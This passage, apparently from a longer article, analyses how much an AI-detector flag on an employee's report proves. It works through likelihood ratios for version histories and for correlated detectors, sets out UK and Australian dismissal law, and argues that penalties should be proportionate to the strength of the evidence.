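Take the company in the earlier example, where 2% of documents break the rule and a detector flag has a 52% chance of being right. The manager can update that figure with the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 52% chance equals odds of about 1.08 to 1. Suppose the company flags two employees and then opens their version histories. The shares in this table are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

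| What the history shows | Share of rule-breakers with such a history | Share of wrongly flagged writers with one | Likelihood ratio | Chance the rule was broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual writing and revision | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 19% |
| One large paste and no earlier draft | 60% | 5% | 12 | 93% |

The two employees received the same flag but now have very different chances of having broken the rule. These estimates also depend on the assumptions. If typing simulators let half of all rule-breakers produce a gradual history, the ratio would rise to 0.56, and the first employee's chance of having broken the rule would be 38% instead of 19%.

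The ratio of 12 depends on the missing draft. Most of the wrong flags in this company fall on people who polished their work with AI, as the rules allow, and many of them will have pasted the polished version back into the document. If half of them did, about 44% of the wrongly flagged documents would contain a large paste. The ratio for a paste alone would then be only 1.4, and the chance of a breach about 60%. A manager who relied on how rare large pastes are among staff in general would greatly overestimate that chance, because the comparison should be with the innocent people the detector tends to flag.

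A second detector adds much less evidence than it seems to, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. The first flag raised the chance of a breach from 2% to 52%, a likelihood ratio of about 53. A second flag would multiply the odds by 53 again, raising the chance to 98%, only if the two detectors' mistakes were independent. Desai and colleagues found that the newest AI models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of 1,000 recent news articles, and that the models mostly cited the same evidence as one another. Suppose the second detector flags 99% of the documents that the first flagged correctly and 90% of those it flagged wrongly. Its flag then has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and raises the chance of a breach only from 52% to 54%.

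Disagreement between detectors is also hard to interpret. Park and colleagues found that an editor's corrections can raise one detector's score and lower another's.

Style comparison may share the detector's mistakes. Zeng and Nini suspect that LUAR and another of their methods work partly by recognizing AI prose in general, so the detector and the style comparison could both count the same polished sentences against her. A calendar entry, a chatbot log or the account of a colleague who watched her write is stronger evidence because it has a different source of error. Similarly, if she habitually deletes old files, her missing draft and missing notes count as one piece of evidence because they share a cause.

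### What the law asks of an employer

British tribunals judge dismissals for misconduct by a test from the 1978 case British Home Stores v Burchell. The employer must genuinely believe that the employee did it, have reasonable grounds for that belief, and have investigated as much as was reasonable. Personnel Today explains that the employer doesn't have to prove guilt to a criminal standard or follow criminal procedure. The tribunal doesn't ask whether it would have reached the same conclusion, so an employee who wrote her own report can still lose her claim.

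Employers also get some latitude in how they investigate. Employment Cases Update's *Stuart v London City Airport Ltd [2013] EWCA Civ 973* summarizes the case of a man dismissed after his employer concluded that he meant to take goods from an airport shop without paying. An appeal tribunal faulted the employer for not interviewing more witnesses or checking the security cameras, but the Court of Appeal sided with the employer. But in *William Hill Organisation Ltd v Steele and Another*, betting shop staff dismissed for fraud won because the evidence did not reasonably support the employer's belief in their guilt.

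No tribunal seems to have ruled on a dismissal that rested on an AI detector. According to *Generative AI and dismissal* (Rhodes and Hornsey, 2026), the manager has to decide on the balance of probabilities, meaning whether a breach is more likely than not. A 52% chance meets that standard, although nearly half of the people dismissed on it would be innocent. The requirement to investigate protects innocent staff better, because an employer that dismissed someone without checking a version history on its own system would struggle to show that its investigation was reasonable.

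Rhodes and Hornsey warn that if a manager asks a chatbot whether the employee is guilty, the tribunal may doubt that the manager formed a genuine belief, and the prompts and answers will probably have to be disclosed. It would be safer for the investigator to use a model only to find passages worth asking about. The manager should then read those passages and reach a conclusion without it. Mistakes will cost more from January 2027, when Britain removes the cap on compensation and shortens the service that employees need before they can claim, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal*.

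Australia is stricter on one point. The Fair Work Commission decides for itself whether the misconduct happened, so an employer whose sincere and reasonable mistake would be excused in Britain can lose in Australia. The Commission also considers whether the employer told the employee the reason for dismissal and gave her a chance to respond.

### Matching the penalty to the evidence

The strength of the evidence should limit how severe the penalty can be, and the seriousness of the breach should determine the penalty within that limit. If the evidence puts the chance of a breach at 93%, seven in every hundred people facing equally strong evidence would not have broken the rule. An employer might accept that error rate for a warning that expires after a year, but hardly for a dismissal. It should dismiss someone only if the breach is serious enough to justify it and there is direct evidence,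 such as an admission or a log of the prompt that produced the section.

Direct evidence of AI use doesn't always call for a heavy penalty. A year before his exam, Yang handed in homework containing a stray instruction to rewrite the text and make it "more casual, like a foreign student write but no ai". He said he had used AI only to check his English, and the university gave him a warning, TechSpot reports. The instruction strongly suggested that AI had been involved, but it was weak evidence of how much of the work AI had done.

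When the evidence leaves the chance of a breach near 50%, the employer shouldn't record a finding. Even a mild penalty, given as a compromise, counts against the person. Newby only had to attend a workshop, but his parents learned that a second alleged offense could lead to expulsion. An employee whose natural style sets off the detector is likely to be flagged again.

The employer can still act without deciding who wrote the report. It can send the report back for missing sources, or ask the whole team to draft the next one in the company's editor and keep the version history.
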